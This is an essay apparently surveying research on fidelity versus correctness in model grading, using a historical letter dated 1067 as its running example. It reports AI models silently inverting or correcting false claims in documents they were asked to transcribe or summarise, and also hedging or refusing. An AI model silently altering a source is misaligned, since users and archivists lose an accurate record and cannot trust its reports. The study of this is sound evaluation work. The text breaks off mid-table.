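# When graders reward correctness although the task asked for fidelity: reward models, factuality graders and LLM judges

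## Fidelity and correctness: two standards for judging the same answer

People often ask language models to reproduce what a document contains by transcribing, quoting, translating or summarising it, or by extracting data from it. But the scores that developers use to train and test these models often measure whether the output is true. The difference matters mainly when the document contains an error, because a faithful output repeats the error, and a model that did what the user asked then gets a lower score. How often this happens, and whether it teaches models to change the texts people give them, are empirical questions.

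Suppose an archivist gives a model an old letter by an amateur historian. The letter makes five claims: that Harold followed Edward the Confessor as king of England, that Harold was Edward's son, that William of Normandy landed at Pevensey, that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067, and that Harold died in it. Two are false, since Harold was Edward's brother-in-law and the battle took place in 1066.

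If the archivist wants a transcription, the model should keep the wrong date, 1067. The mistake is part of the letter, and it may be the part a historian cares about, since errors help scholars work out which earlier text a writer copied from. A French translation must also keep 1067, because French readers should get the same letter as English readers. A summary may leave the date out, but if it includes the date, it must use the writer's.

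Proofreading is harder to classify. An archivist who wants a typed copy proofread against the original wants 1067 left alone. An author who wants a draft proofread before printing would probably want to know that the date is wrong, though most would prefer a query in the margin to a silent change. If the archivist asks "When was the battle?", the letter is just bad evidence and the answer is 1066, but the answer is 1067 if the question begins with "according to the letter".

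Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, built test items in which the passage stays the same but the right answer depends on the task. They wrote passages that contradict a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what the model stored in its weights during training. One passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. A model asked to extract the relevant sentence should return the one about the dance party, and a model told to answer from the passage alone should also give the dance party as the cause. If told to use its own knowledge, the model should ignore the passage. If told to use both, it should give both accounts and explain that they conflict.

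### Two definitions and four combinations

Fidelity means that an output agrees with the source the model had to reproduce or report, whether or not the source is true. Correctness means that an output agrees with the facts. In a fidelity task, such as transcribing, quoting, translating or summarising, the source is the standard for judging the output. Many researchers call fidelity "faithfulness", but they also use that word for whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which is a separate subject.

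The distinction comes from research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated summaries that are unfaithful to a document from summaries that are factually wrong, and used "factual hallucination" for true content that the document does not contain. They found no consensus in their field on whether a summary may include such content, but argued that it may if the content improves the summary. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), "hallucination" first meant unfaithfulness to a source and later came to cover falsehood about the world as well. Some surveys now separate the two meanings again. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, has one category for factuality and another for faithfulness. A reported "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret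 without knowing which of the two was counted.

Since an output can meet either standard without the other, there are four combinations. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, use all four to label sentences in answers to search queries. Applied to a transcription of the archivist's letter, they look like this:

| Line in the transcription | Agrees with the letter | True |
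|---|---|---|
| Harold died in the battle | yes | yes |
| The battle took place in 1067 | yes | no |
| The battle took place in 1066 | no | yes |
| The battle took place in 1068 | no | no |

Graders will agree about Harold's death and about 1068, which is simply a copying error. They will disagree about the other two dates, because someone grading for fidelity passes 1067 and fails 1066, while someone grading for correctness does the opposite.

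Ma and colleagues study question answering, where the user wants the truth, so an answer that is faithful to its source but false counts as an error. They worry about models that trust their documents too much. One of their examples shows how easily the two standards can be confused. Asked when George Orwell wrote *1984*, a model answers 1949, which the document gives as the year of publication. Orwell wrote the book in 1948. Ma and colleagues attribute the error to over-reliance on a misleading source. But the document doesn't say when he wrote the book, so the answer is also unfaithful, and a careful reader could have caught the mistake using the document alone.

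### Why a true source hides the difference

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the two standards into rules for flagging an answer. The answer is broken into claims, and R is the reference text.

- The faithfulness rule flags the answer if it contains at least one claim that R does not support.
- The factual-correctness rule flags the answer if it contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or at least one specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is untrue.

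Now suppose everything in R is true. Any claim R supports is then also true, so a faithful answer cannot contain a falsehood. An answer that contradicts R must contain a false claim, so it breaks both rules. The rules can differ only over claims that R neither supports nor contradicts. If the reference is "1066" and a model answers "14 October 1066", the day is correct but is not in the reference, so the answer breaks only the faithfulness rule.

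Valjakka and colleagues study that remaining case, which is the reverse of the archivist's problem. The makers of question-answering benchmarks usually want to measure correctness, but their automatic labels may instead measure agreement with a short answer key, in which case a model loses credit for adding something true. The researchers accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summarisation and for answers that a model must base on retrieved documents.

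A transcription adds nothing, so even this case disappears when the source is true. If a letter gives the correct date, 1066, a model that copies the page and a model that recognises the subject and writes down what it has stored will both write 1066. A grader applying either standard can tell them apart only if the letter gives a wrong date, such as 1067. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing faithfulness benchmarks for using benign sources, which let a model score well even if it rewrites documents that conflict with its training.

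If the archivist's letter replaces R, no date can pass the factual-correctness rule. The rule flags 1067 because the date is untrue, and 1066 because it contradicts the letter. This is not a mistake by Valjakka and colleagues, who wrote the rule for answer keys, which are supposed to be true. But anyone applying a question-answering rule to transcription first needs to check what the rule assumes about the reference. Correctness as defined above needs only the half of the rule that checks whether the answer is true.

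### A third option: disclosed disagreement

A model that has learned the correct date, 1066, can transcribe the letter's 1067 as written and add a note: "The letter has 1067; the battle took place in 1066." This is disclosed disagreement, which means reporting the source as it stands and saying separately that it appears to be wrong. Human editors have long done the same with "[sic]" and footnotes. In silent override, by contrast, a model changes the content of the source without telling the reader. Models have done this in tests.

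One reason to flag an apparent error in a note, rather than correct it in the transcription, is that the model may be mistaken. In England the new year once began on 25 March, so a document from the time could correctly date the execution of Charles I to January 1648, although modern readers know the date as January 1649. A model that silently changed the year would damage an accurate record, and nobody reading the transcription could tell. A mistaken note does much less harm, because the original date is still there beside it.

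Zahraei and colleagues allow for open disagreement in their grading scheme. A faithful report is acceptable with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. Most other responses to a doubtful claim count as failures, including weakening it, labelling it false within the summary, or reversing it without saying so. A summary that continues "However, the correct value is..." also fails, even though its reader learns both the claim and the objection. It differs from an acceptable disclaimer in how clearly the model separates the claim from the objection, and that difference can be small. For example, the scheme treats changing "confirmed" to "claims" as a failure, but its own example of an acceptable disclaimer begins "The study claims".

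They also distinguish requests to report what a source says, such as "summarize what this document claims", from requests for guidance on what to do, such as "should I drink bleach?" They apply the fidelity standard, and their complaint about silent changes, only to reports. Someone who asks for guidance needs an answer about the world, whatever the document says.

Disclosing disagreement with a source has drawbacks. Notes on every doubtful sentence would make a transcription tiresome to read, and some formats have no room for them, such as a database field that holds a single date for the battle. Answers with such notes are also awkward to grade. A strict faithfulness rule counts the note as a fault because the letter does not support 1066, and a strict correctness rule counts the copied line as a fault because 1067 is untrue. The answer can therefore lose marks under both rules, even though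 it serves the archivist better than a bare copy or a silent correction. To give it full credit, a grader has to check the copy against the letter and the note against the facts.

### How a grade becomes behaviour

This matters beyond test design because grades also shape the models. A grader is any person or program that scores outputs for training or testing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the standard way developers use these scores to shape a model's behavior. They first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, which gives it most of its parametric knowledge. Then they train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and after that on grades.

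The usual raw material is preference data. For one prompt there are two outputs, and a person or another model marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which is normally a language model altered so that it produces a single number for a prompt and an output. Write r(chosen) and r(rejected) for the two numbers. The reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would pick the chosen output is

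P = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to make this probability high across the data by minimising −log P. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it is about 0.88 whether the chosen and rejected outputs score 2 and 0 or 12 and 10.

A pair of this kind doesn't record why the annotator preferred one answer. Suppose an annotator compares two transcriptions of the archivist's letter and picks the one with 1066. The annotator may have checked the date and forgotten the task, or may have liked the tidier layout and never looked at the date. The label is the same in both cases, and the reward model learns whatever pattern best fits thousands of such choices.

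Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes outputs for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Developers repeat this many times, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The language model might attempt the letter eight times, writing 1067 in six attempts and 1066 in two. If the reward model scores those two higher, each round makes 1066 a little more likely, even though nobody wrote a rule about correcting letters. If all eight attempts have 1067, the algorithm has no such difference to learn from.

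Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It works on the preference pairs directly and raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]).

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an output, π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, and Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected output's falling further. If the pairs mark faithful copies of false statements as rejected, DPO makes those copies less likely without producing an intermediate score that someone could inspect.

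Models now make most of these judgements. An LLM judge is a language model prompted with instructions for grading another model's output, often by comparing two answers and naming the better one. Developers use such judges to run tests and to produce preference data, so a judge's standard can influence the next model's training. Some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt, and use the resulting score as the reward in reinforcement learning. A judge also has parametric knowledge. If it learned 1066 in training and the prompt does not make clear that the task is transcription, it may mark 1067 as a mistake.

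Factuality graders split an output into claims, check each one against outside evidence such as search results, and combine the verdicts into a score. This gives a more detailed picture than one mark for the whole answer. But as Valjakka and colleagues point out about claim-by-claim methods in general, splitting an answer into smaller units does not determine which standard to judge them by. In the transcription, "The battle took place in 1067" is a single claim that passes if the grader checks it against the letter and fails if the grader checks it against an encyclopedia.

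## Tests of whether models copy, transcribe and summarise erroneous text as written

The simplest way to test fidelity is to ask a model to repeat a sentence that contains a mistake. Joe Cavanagh, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Derik Kauffman designed such a test, Resisting Correction, for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get bigger. The test was one of 11 winners among 99 entries, and McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues published the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023).

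Each of the 7,344 items contains an instruction to repeat the input, example sentences with exact copies, and a sentence with something odd in it, whose copy breaks off just before the odd word. In one item, the sentence contains "prios" where the writer meant "priors". Other items change a word in a famous quotation or make a singular noun plural. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "prios" and "priors" as the next word, without having it generate any text. The model passes if it gives the typo the higher probability.

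Small models usually passed, while larger models, trained with more computation, failed more often. Four series (PaLM, OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla) showed signs of a U shape, with accuracy falling as the models grew and then recovering among the largest. Chinchilla was the only series in which the largest model did better than the smallest.

The decline was steeper in two series that had been trained further on human judgements. One was a GPT-3 series that OpenAI had fine-tuned on model outputs that people had rated highly. The other was an Anthropic series trained against a reward model. McKenzie and colleagues found the steeper decline surprising because such training is meant to make models better at following instructions. It would be expected if raters had favoured tidy text, but it is weak evidence that they did. The Anthropic models were designed to take input as dialogue, and the researchers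 note that giving them plain text may have influenced the results.

These models are now several years old, and choosing between two words is a long way from transcribing a page.

### Transcribing pages with altered words

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon, July 2026) came closer to testing real transcription. Its test set, FaithC4, has 1,455 single-page documents, with 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. The researchers took ordinary web text, changed about 5% of the characters on each page, and rendered the result as a clean, legible image. Because they made the changes themselves, they knew exactly what a faithful transcription should contain.

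They altered words in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the inner letters, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Visual substitution swaps in letters of similar shape, giving "stsndord". Random substitution replaces every letter and leaves something like "xkpmewqi". (They did not scramble the Chinese pages, because Chinese has no spaces to mark where words begin and end.)

Eight of the 15 systems were general vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Five were vision-language models specialised for optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of page images into text. The other two, Tesseract and docTR, were traditional OCR programs that don't use a large language model. The general models got a short prompt to extract all the text, with no warning about odd spellings.

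Lee and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words on the page. On the English pages, the alterations raised it by at most 0.72 percentage points for the traditional programs and by up to 6.9 points for the general models, though by at most 0.23 points for one of them, Gemini-3-Flash.

An increase in errors could mean that a model is correcting the text or that it is struggling to read it. To distinguish the two, Lee and colleagues counted the mistakes on scrambled words in which the system had written the original, unscrambled word. These made up 0% of the mistakes for the traditional programs and Gemini-3-Flash, 27% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for olmOCR-2, a specialised OCR model.

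These percentages are easy to misread. Lee and colleagues describe them in places as shares of all the altered words, but their categories add up to 100% without including correct copies, so they must be shares of the mistakes. Mistakes were fairly rare. Multiplying each system's error rate on scrambled words by the share of errors that restored the original gives a rough rate of actual correction:

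| System | Scrambled words misread | Misreadings that restored the original | Scrambled words corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2 | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

Even the worst of these systems left about 95 in 100 scrambled words uncorrected, but over a thousand pages an archivist could still end up with many silent corrections.

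Altered words also led to mistakes elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.40% on clean pages to 2.93% on pages with scrambled words. Because unaltered words make up most of the page, they account for about nine in ten of the model's errors on those pages. The overall increase in errors is therefore a poor measure of how much a model corrects. Lee and colleagues suspect that the errors on unaltered words and the corrections of altered ones have a common cause.

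They also told two models that the page might contain typos or scrambled words and instructed them not to fix any. This reduced the extra errors by roughly a third for most kinds of alteration, and by almost half for Qwen3-VL-4B on scrambled words. But it slightly raised both models' error rates on clean pages, from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

Model size had a less simple effect than in Resisting Correction. In two families of Qwen models, the alterations harmed the 2-billion-parameter versions least. The 4-billion versions did worse, and larger versions did about as well as the 4-billion ones or better. One family also had a 0.8-billion version, which the alterations affected more than any other model in that family.

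All these pages were synthetic. Lee and colleagues tested real ones by having systems find product identifiers in 150 PDF files from product-compliance work. Identifiers such as B0CNSR37BD resemble no word, so a model has nothing plausible to correct them to. Most models that read the pages directly did worse than a two-step process in which an OCR system transcribed the page and a language model then searched the text. The median F1 score was 69% for direct reading and 94% for the two-step process. F1 combines the share of identifiers a system finds with the share of its answers that are right. These results are evidence about reading errors, but they don't show models replacing an unlikely string with a likelier one.

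### Summarising documents that make false claims

Scrambled words are neither true nor false, so testing whether models change a source because it is factually wrong requires documents that differ only in whether their claims are true. Zahraei and colleagues built a set of these documents, FaithConflict, and published it in October 2026.

It has 940 matched pairs of documents, which average about 264 words each. Each document announces that a large study at several institutions has reached some conclusion. One version gives a conclusion that models should agree with, such as "The integral of x³ is x⁴/4 + C". The other is identical except that the conclusion conflicts with what models have learned, in this case "The integral of x³ is x⁴ + C". In the main test, a model writes a one-sentence summary, and an LLM judge decides whether it reports the conclusion as the document gives it.

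The main measure, FaithGap, compares the two versions:

FaithGap = (rate of faithful summaries when the model agrees with the source) − (rate when it disagrees).

GPT-4o was faithful to 99.1% of the documents it should agree with and 78.6% of those it should disagree with. Its FaithGap is the difference, 20.5 percentage points. Of the 940 pairs, it was faithful only to the version it should agree with in 201 and only to the other version in 8, and the difference of 193 pairs is 20.5% of the total. The subtraction is useful because a model that is bad at summarising in general will fail on both versions, and those failures cancel out.

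Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 models, some of which were versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. All had a positive gap, from 3.8 points for an early version of Tulu-3 8B to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tended to have larger gaps within a family. For example, the gap was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version. The pattern was weaker across families. DeepSeek-V3, one of the three frontier models in the study, had a gap of 15.8 points, well below the 70B Llama's.

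#### Plain errors and harmful claims

The overall gap combines two problems. FaithConflict has 248 pairs about plain facts and mathematics, where the claim is false but otherwise unobjectionable. Another 386 pairs involve claims that safety training might teach a model to avoid, such as medical misinformation and racial stereotypes. The remaining 306 concern contested questions in politics, history and science.

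The average gap was 16.8 points for facts and mathematics, 30.7 for safety-related claims, and about zero for contested questions. A model that refuses to summarise a racist document may be responding to the harm and not to the error, so only the figure for facts and mathematics bears directly on correctness. The division isn't perfect, since a document claiming the Earth is flat counts as safety-related although its claim is simply false. But using the overall gap or the safety figure would exaggerate how far models change a source merely because it is wrong.

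The gap for facts and mathematics alone ranged from zero for the early Tulu model to 32.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It grew with model size in four of the five families that allow a comparison. The gap was near zero for contested questions, which suggests that models change a claim when they have learned a confident answer that conflicts with it, and otherwise mostly report the claim as written.

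#### What the models did instead

Zahraei and colleagues sorted the unfaithful summaries into six classes. A model might hedge the claim, label it false, append a correction, or silently invert it by attributing the opposite claim to the document. It might also refuse to write a summary, or reframe the document as satire, fiction or a thought experiment.

FaithGap treats all six as equally bad, though an archivist would much prefer an appended correction to a silent inversion. The full results allow a closer look at what the three frontier models did with documents containing false facts or mathematics. These figures are from runs without a system prompt, the general instruction that normally precedes a user's request:

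| Model | Reported as written | Hedged or labelled | Correction appended | Silently inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.1% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 4.4% | 25.4% | 4.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least faithful of the three models on the overall measure, but it silently reversed the fewest claims. Most of its failures were corrections that the reader could see, which break the rule for a summary but are much closer to disclosed disagreement than to silent override. When the errors were plain, the three models silently reversed the claim in about 4 to 9% of cases.

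The hedging class also includes some summaries that many editors would accept. The judge's instructions list "according to the document" as a distancing phrase, so a summary that reports a claim exactly but attributes it to the document can count as unfaithful. If models add such phrases mainly to claims they disagree with, the gap should include that difference in treatment, although attributing a claim is not the same as changing it.

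#### Reasoning before answering

In FaithConflict, asking models to reason step by step before summarising usually made them follow the task less closely. The overall gap widened in 17 of the 22 models, and for Llama-3.1 70B it rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. On facts and mathematics, the gap widened in 21 of the 22.

Much of that increase was hedging. On false factual and mathematical documents, GPT-4o hedged 3.2% of the time when it answered directly and 20.6% of the time when it reasoned first. Its rate of silently inverting the claims barely changed, from 6.5% to 6.0%.

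The written reasoning sometimes shows how a correction came about. In about 18% of the false mathematical documents, GPT-4o worked out its own answer and reported that instead of the document's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote that the claim was wrong and that it would flag the error. But in another 23% of the mathematical documents, the judge classed GPT-4o's reasoning as a silent override, meaning that it discussed matters such as the document's structure and never mentioned a change.

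Claude Sonnet 4.6's results also show that a failure may not appear in the gap. When the model reasoned first, its rate of faithful summaries fell to 10.3% for claims it should disagree with and 42.4% for claims it should agree with. It treated the documents in general as suspect and often described even the true ones as fictional or hypothetical. Because both rates fell, the gap between them stayed at about 32 points.

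That suspicion is understandable, because no real team of researchers at several institutions would announce that it had confirmed the value of an integral. Zahraei and colleagues chose the official tone to make the claims look credible, but for some claims it may instead make the document look like a test or a hoax.

#### How far to trust the judge

The judge was a language model, Qwen-2.5 32B Instruct, whose own knowledge might have led it to mark faithful reports of false claims as failures. Zahraei and colleagues told it that the claims might be deliberately false and instructed it to compare the summary only with the document. They also withheld the label showing which version of the pair it was judging, though a judge could often infer this.

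To check the judge, five people labelled 100 outputs. They agreed almost perfectly on whether each output was faithful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.952. This measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means complete agreement. Their majority label matched the judge's on all 100 outputs. When they assigned each output to a more specific class, their kappa was 0.869 and the majority label matched the judge's on 99% of outputs.

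This is good evidence that the judge followed its instructions, but the sample is small. Even with no disagreements in 100 randomly chosen cases, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. All 100 outputs also came from a single model. The agreement doesn't show whether the instructions were right to count attribution as hedging, since the people used the same instructions.

#### Other formats and real posts

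To check that the gaps weren't limited to summaries, Zahraei and colleagues gave models the same documents in three other formats. The models had to answer a question about what the study concluded, choose whether the document supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither (an entailment test), and extract the main conclusion exactly as stated.

For the 19 open-weight models, the average gap on facts and mathematics was 9.5 points for questions and 13.2 for entailment, compared with about 17 for summaries. The first two may be smaller because the prompts for questions and entailment told the model to rely only on the document. Any gap in the entailment test is striking, because the model only has to recognise that a document supports a claim the document plainly makes, and hedged wording cannot explain a wrong choice.

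Zahraei and colleagues also asked seven models to summarise 328 short Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the direct summaries were unfaithful. Most of the failures were hedges, and only 2 of the 4,592 responses were silent inversions. All seven models failed less often when they reasoned first, unlike with the artificial announcements.

The posts have no matched true versions, so nobody knows how often the models would have hedged if the posts had been true. "The author claims" is a normal way to summarise a stranger's post about health, true or false. This weakens the researchers' description of these rates as a lower bound on how often models change such posts because of their training. The finding about silent inversion is more useful because it suggests that rates from the artificial documents may not carry over to ordinary text. Models reversed many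 of the confident announcements about safety-related topics but almost none of these informal posts.

Zahraei and colleagues caution that their controlled figures are not an estimate of what happens in deployment. They mention clinical and legal documents as places where silent changes would do damage, but they tested neither. They also tried two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in the three additional formats, but dropped both because the outputs were empty or unusable.

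### Why two tests of extraction disagree

Extraction produced the largest gap in FaithConflict, 45.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it should be the easiest of these tasks because the model only has to find a sentence and copy it. By contrast, Sun and colleagues used the same passages for five tasks and found that contradicting a model's knowledge had little effect on extraction.

Sun and colleagues tested five open-weight models and GPT-5.2. They first questioned each model in several ways to find which answers it gave consistently. Then they gave it passages that agreed with those answers, contradicted them plausibly, or contradicted them absurdly, such as one about a dance party on Phobos. Some models even did slightly better on the extraction task with the absurd passages.

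Models did worse on the other tasks. When told to answer from the passage alone, every model was less accurate if the passage contradicted its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 lost the most, scoring about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with what it knew. It also had trouble when told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, scoring 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge and only 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. If GPT-5.2 simply preferred its own knowledge, a contradictory passage should have done little harm on this task, so its problem seems to be keeping the two sources apart when the task requires it.

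The disagreement over extraction comes mostly from one model. For the other 21 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested, the available extraction gaps range from −1.3 to 12.1 points, and GPT-4o's is 9.0. These results are fairly close to what Sun and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not in the other experiment, and GPT-5.2 was not in FaithConflict, so no frontier model was tested in both.

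The material also differed. Sun and colleagues drew their questions from collections of factual disputes, while two-fifths of the FaithConflict pairs involve misinformation or prejudice that a model may refuse to repeat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time when asked to summarise documents of that kind. Refusals probably also explain a good part of its extraction gap.

They can't explain the whole gap if they were confined to the safety-related documents. A gap of 45.4 points corresponds to about 427 of the 940 pairs, and only 386 pairs are safety-related. Even if Claude failed on all of those, about 41 failures must have come from other pairs. Contested questions produced almost no gap in the other formats, so some of these were probably plain errors of fact or mathematics. A breakdown of the extraction results by topic would settle this, but Zahraei and colleagues do not give one.

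The wording and scoring may have contributed. Sun and colleagues asked for a sentence from the passage and compared the answer with a list of acceptable extracts. The FaithConflict prompt asks for the conclusion "exactly as it is stated" but tells the model to write a sentence that captures it, which leaves more room for rewording. Its judge also penalises hedges, labels and added comments, so a model could copy the key words correctly and still fail.

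The two experiments suggest that most models can copy a false sentence when the task is clearly to copy, but that they are less likely to preserve the error when they have to put the content in their own words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception that needs a separate explanation.

### The language-prior explanation

These failures may have a simpler cause than graders that reward correct answers. Most of the text that a language model learns to predict spells words correctly and puts the Battle of Hastings in 1066, so the model develops a strong expectation, or prior, about what comes next. That prior can outweigh the text it is given. McKenzie and colleagues explained Resisting Correction this way, suggesting that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

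Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the archivist's request and the letter together favour 1067 over 1066 by 50 to 1, while a small model's prior favours 1066 by 10 to 1. If these odds multiply, the model favours 1067 by 5 to 1. A larger model knows the date better, so its prior might favour 1066 by 300 to 1. If it is only slightly better at copying, so that the request and letter favour 1067 by 100 to 1, it favours 1066 by 3 to 1. A still larger model might have a prior of 500 to 1 but copy so reliably that the request and letter favour 1067 by 5,000 to 1, and it would then favour 1067 by 10 to 1. This would produce the U shape seen in some of the later results.

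Findings from the Inverse Scaling Prize fit this explanation. Most of the models it tested had been trained only to predict text, so graders' rewards cannot have caused their failures. Another winning task, Memo Trap, asked models to write a quotation ending in "heavy" and gave them the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to continue with "fonder", the proverb's usual ending.

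In FaithC4, Lee and colleagues highlighted single words on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read them. The model restored the original in 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with similar-looking letters, but never when the letters were random and there was no recognisable word to restore. Among scrambled words, it corrected up to 10% of those with four to six letters and none with eight or more. This might reflect a prior that applies only when the text is close to a familiar word, since a general preference for correct text would not obviously stop at eight letters.

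They also examined the model's internal activity and found that it generally gave more attention to altered words than to normal ones, so it wasn't simply overlooking them. Corrections were instead linked to how similar the model's internal representation of the altered word remained to that of the original. Of the 20 scrambled words it corrected, 19 were in the quarter of the sample where the two representations were most alike. However, this was one fairly small model, and the similarity might accompany the correction without causing it.

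The strength of a model's prior does not fully explain how often it corrects text. Lee and colleagues argue that systems with stronger priors correct more, but they infer the strength of the prior from the type of system and don't measure it separately. Gemini-3-Flash is a general model and should have a strong prior, yet it restored no scrambled words on the full pages. Corrections made up a larger share of mistakes for olmOCR-2, which was trained specifically for documents, than for any other system. A model with a strong prior can evidently still copy faithfully, and something in how developers build or train a model must affect whether it copies or corrects.

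A preference for likely words also doesn't readily explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 would report a false claim and then add a correction. That looks more like a habit it acquired as an assistant, but it needn't have come from a reward for correctness. Many web articles state a false claim and then debunk it, and the example answers that models imitate before they are graded may do the same.

Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to report only what the document stated raised its rate of faithful summaries on false mathematics from 64.3% to 91.3%. This doesn't settle why its summaries were less faithful without the instruction. The model may have learned from graders that users want a summary to be true rather than faithful to the document, or the instruction may have given the document more weight against the model's prior.

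If a model changes 1067 to 1066, the transcription alone doesn't show why. The model may have assigned 1066 a higher probability from the start, or a grader may have rewarded it for writing 1066. Both causes could also be present, since a reward for correct dates would strengthen an existing tendency. Larger models would probably correct more in either case, because they have learned more dates.

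Separating the effect of preference training from that of the model's prior requires looking at the training as well as the output. One way is to compare the same model before and after preference training, which holds its prior constant. Another is to give a reward model a faithful report and a corrected one and see which it scores higher. Zahraei and colleagues did both, and the gap grew most in models trained with DPO.

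## What the written grading instructions tell people and models to reward

Several developers have published the instructions they gave to the people or models that labelled their preference data. A labeller who followed them carefully would often still not know which of three transcriptions of the archivist's letter is best: one that keeps 1067, one that silently changes it to 1066, or one that keeps 1067 and adds a note.

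### InstructGPT and early human labelling

For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an excerpt from their instructions, which were to favor outputs that are helpful, truthful and harmless.

The instructions use "truthful" to cover both fidelity and correctness. The first example is that a summary "should only use information from input", and the second is a warning against "clearly false information about the world". The instructions explain how to weigh truthfulness against helpfulness, but choosing between 1067 and 1066 requires weighing fidelity against correctness, which are both parts of truthfulness.

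The closest thing to a tie-breaker in the instructions applies to outputs that are about equally helpful but untruthful in different ways. Labellers had to ask which output was more likely to harm the end user, and mark a tie if the task didn't make that clear. A labeller thinking of the archivist should prefer 1067, because a silent correction corrupts the record, but one thinking of a schoolchild who reads the transcription might prefer 1066. If the labeller marks a tie, the pair has no effect on the reward model, because Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties when they trained it.

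This wording comes from the instructions for the final evaluation. When the contractors labelled training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness starts with following the user's intention, so the training instructions favour the faithful copy more clearly than the evaluation instructions do. In tasks such as summarisation, labellers also recorded "hallucinations", which Ouyang and colleagues define as made-up information that is absent from the input. By that definition, 1066 is the hallucination even though it is true.

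The excerpt tells labellers that an output should refute the premise of a question such as "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" That is good advice for questions, but the excerpt doesn't mention transcription or translation, and a labeller could easily extend the advice to false statements in a document.

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers much less guidance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, told those working on helpfulness to pick the "more helpful and honest" response, and mostly let them decide what the words meant. Their tasks could include editing documents as well as answering questions. If a letter gave the wrong date for a battle, one crowdworker might think it honest to report the date in the letter, while another might think it honest to give the real one.

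### UltraFeedback and Tulu 3

Later datasets replaced most of the human labellers with models. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts, obtained four outputs for each, and had GPT-4 score every output from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a family of openly documented models, adapts this method with GPT-4o as the judge and includes all four rubrics.

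The truthfulness rubric has three categories of hallucination: "Contradictory with the World (Factual Error)", "Contradictory with Instruction and Input", and self-contradiction. The faithful copy of the letter falls into the first category and the silent correction into the second. The rubric does not rank these categories. Cui and colleagues combined the same two demands when they instructed some models, before they answered, to be "faithful to factual knowledge as well as given contexts". When the context is false, a model can do both only if it has some way of separating its own claims from those of the source.

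The other three rubrics don't resolve the conflict either:

- Instruction-following depends on the goal of the task and any restrictions, which favours 1067.
- Helpfulness includes "correctness", meaning accurate outputs without misunderstandings or fabrication.
- Honesty depends on whether an output's confidence matches its correctness, and correctness here means agreement with "ground truth" or accurate content. A confident answer with a minor error gets 3 out of 5.

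The honesty rubric in Tulu 3 lets the judge answer "not applicable" for creative writing, where false statements are normal, but makes no such exception for copying, quoting or translating.

Correctness therefore enters three of the four scores, and the result depends on whether the judge measures it against the letter or against history. The following scores are invented, but each fits the wording of the rubrics:

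| Rubric | Judge checks against history: 1067 | Judge checks against history: 1066 | Judge checks against the letter: 1067 | Judge checks against the letter: 1066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
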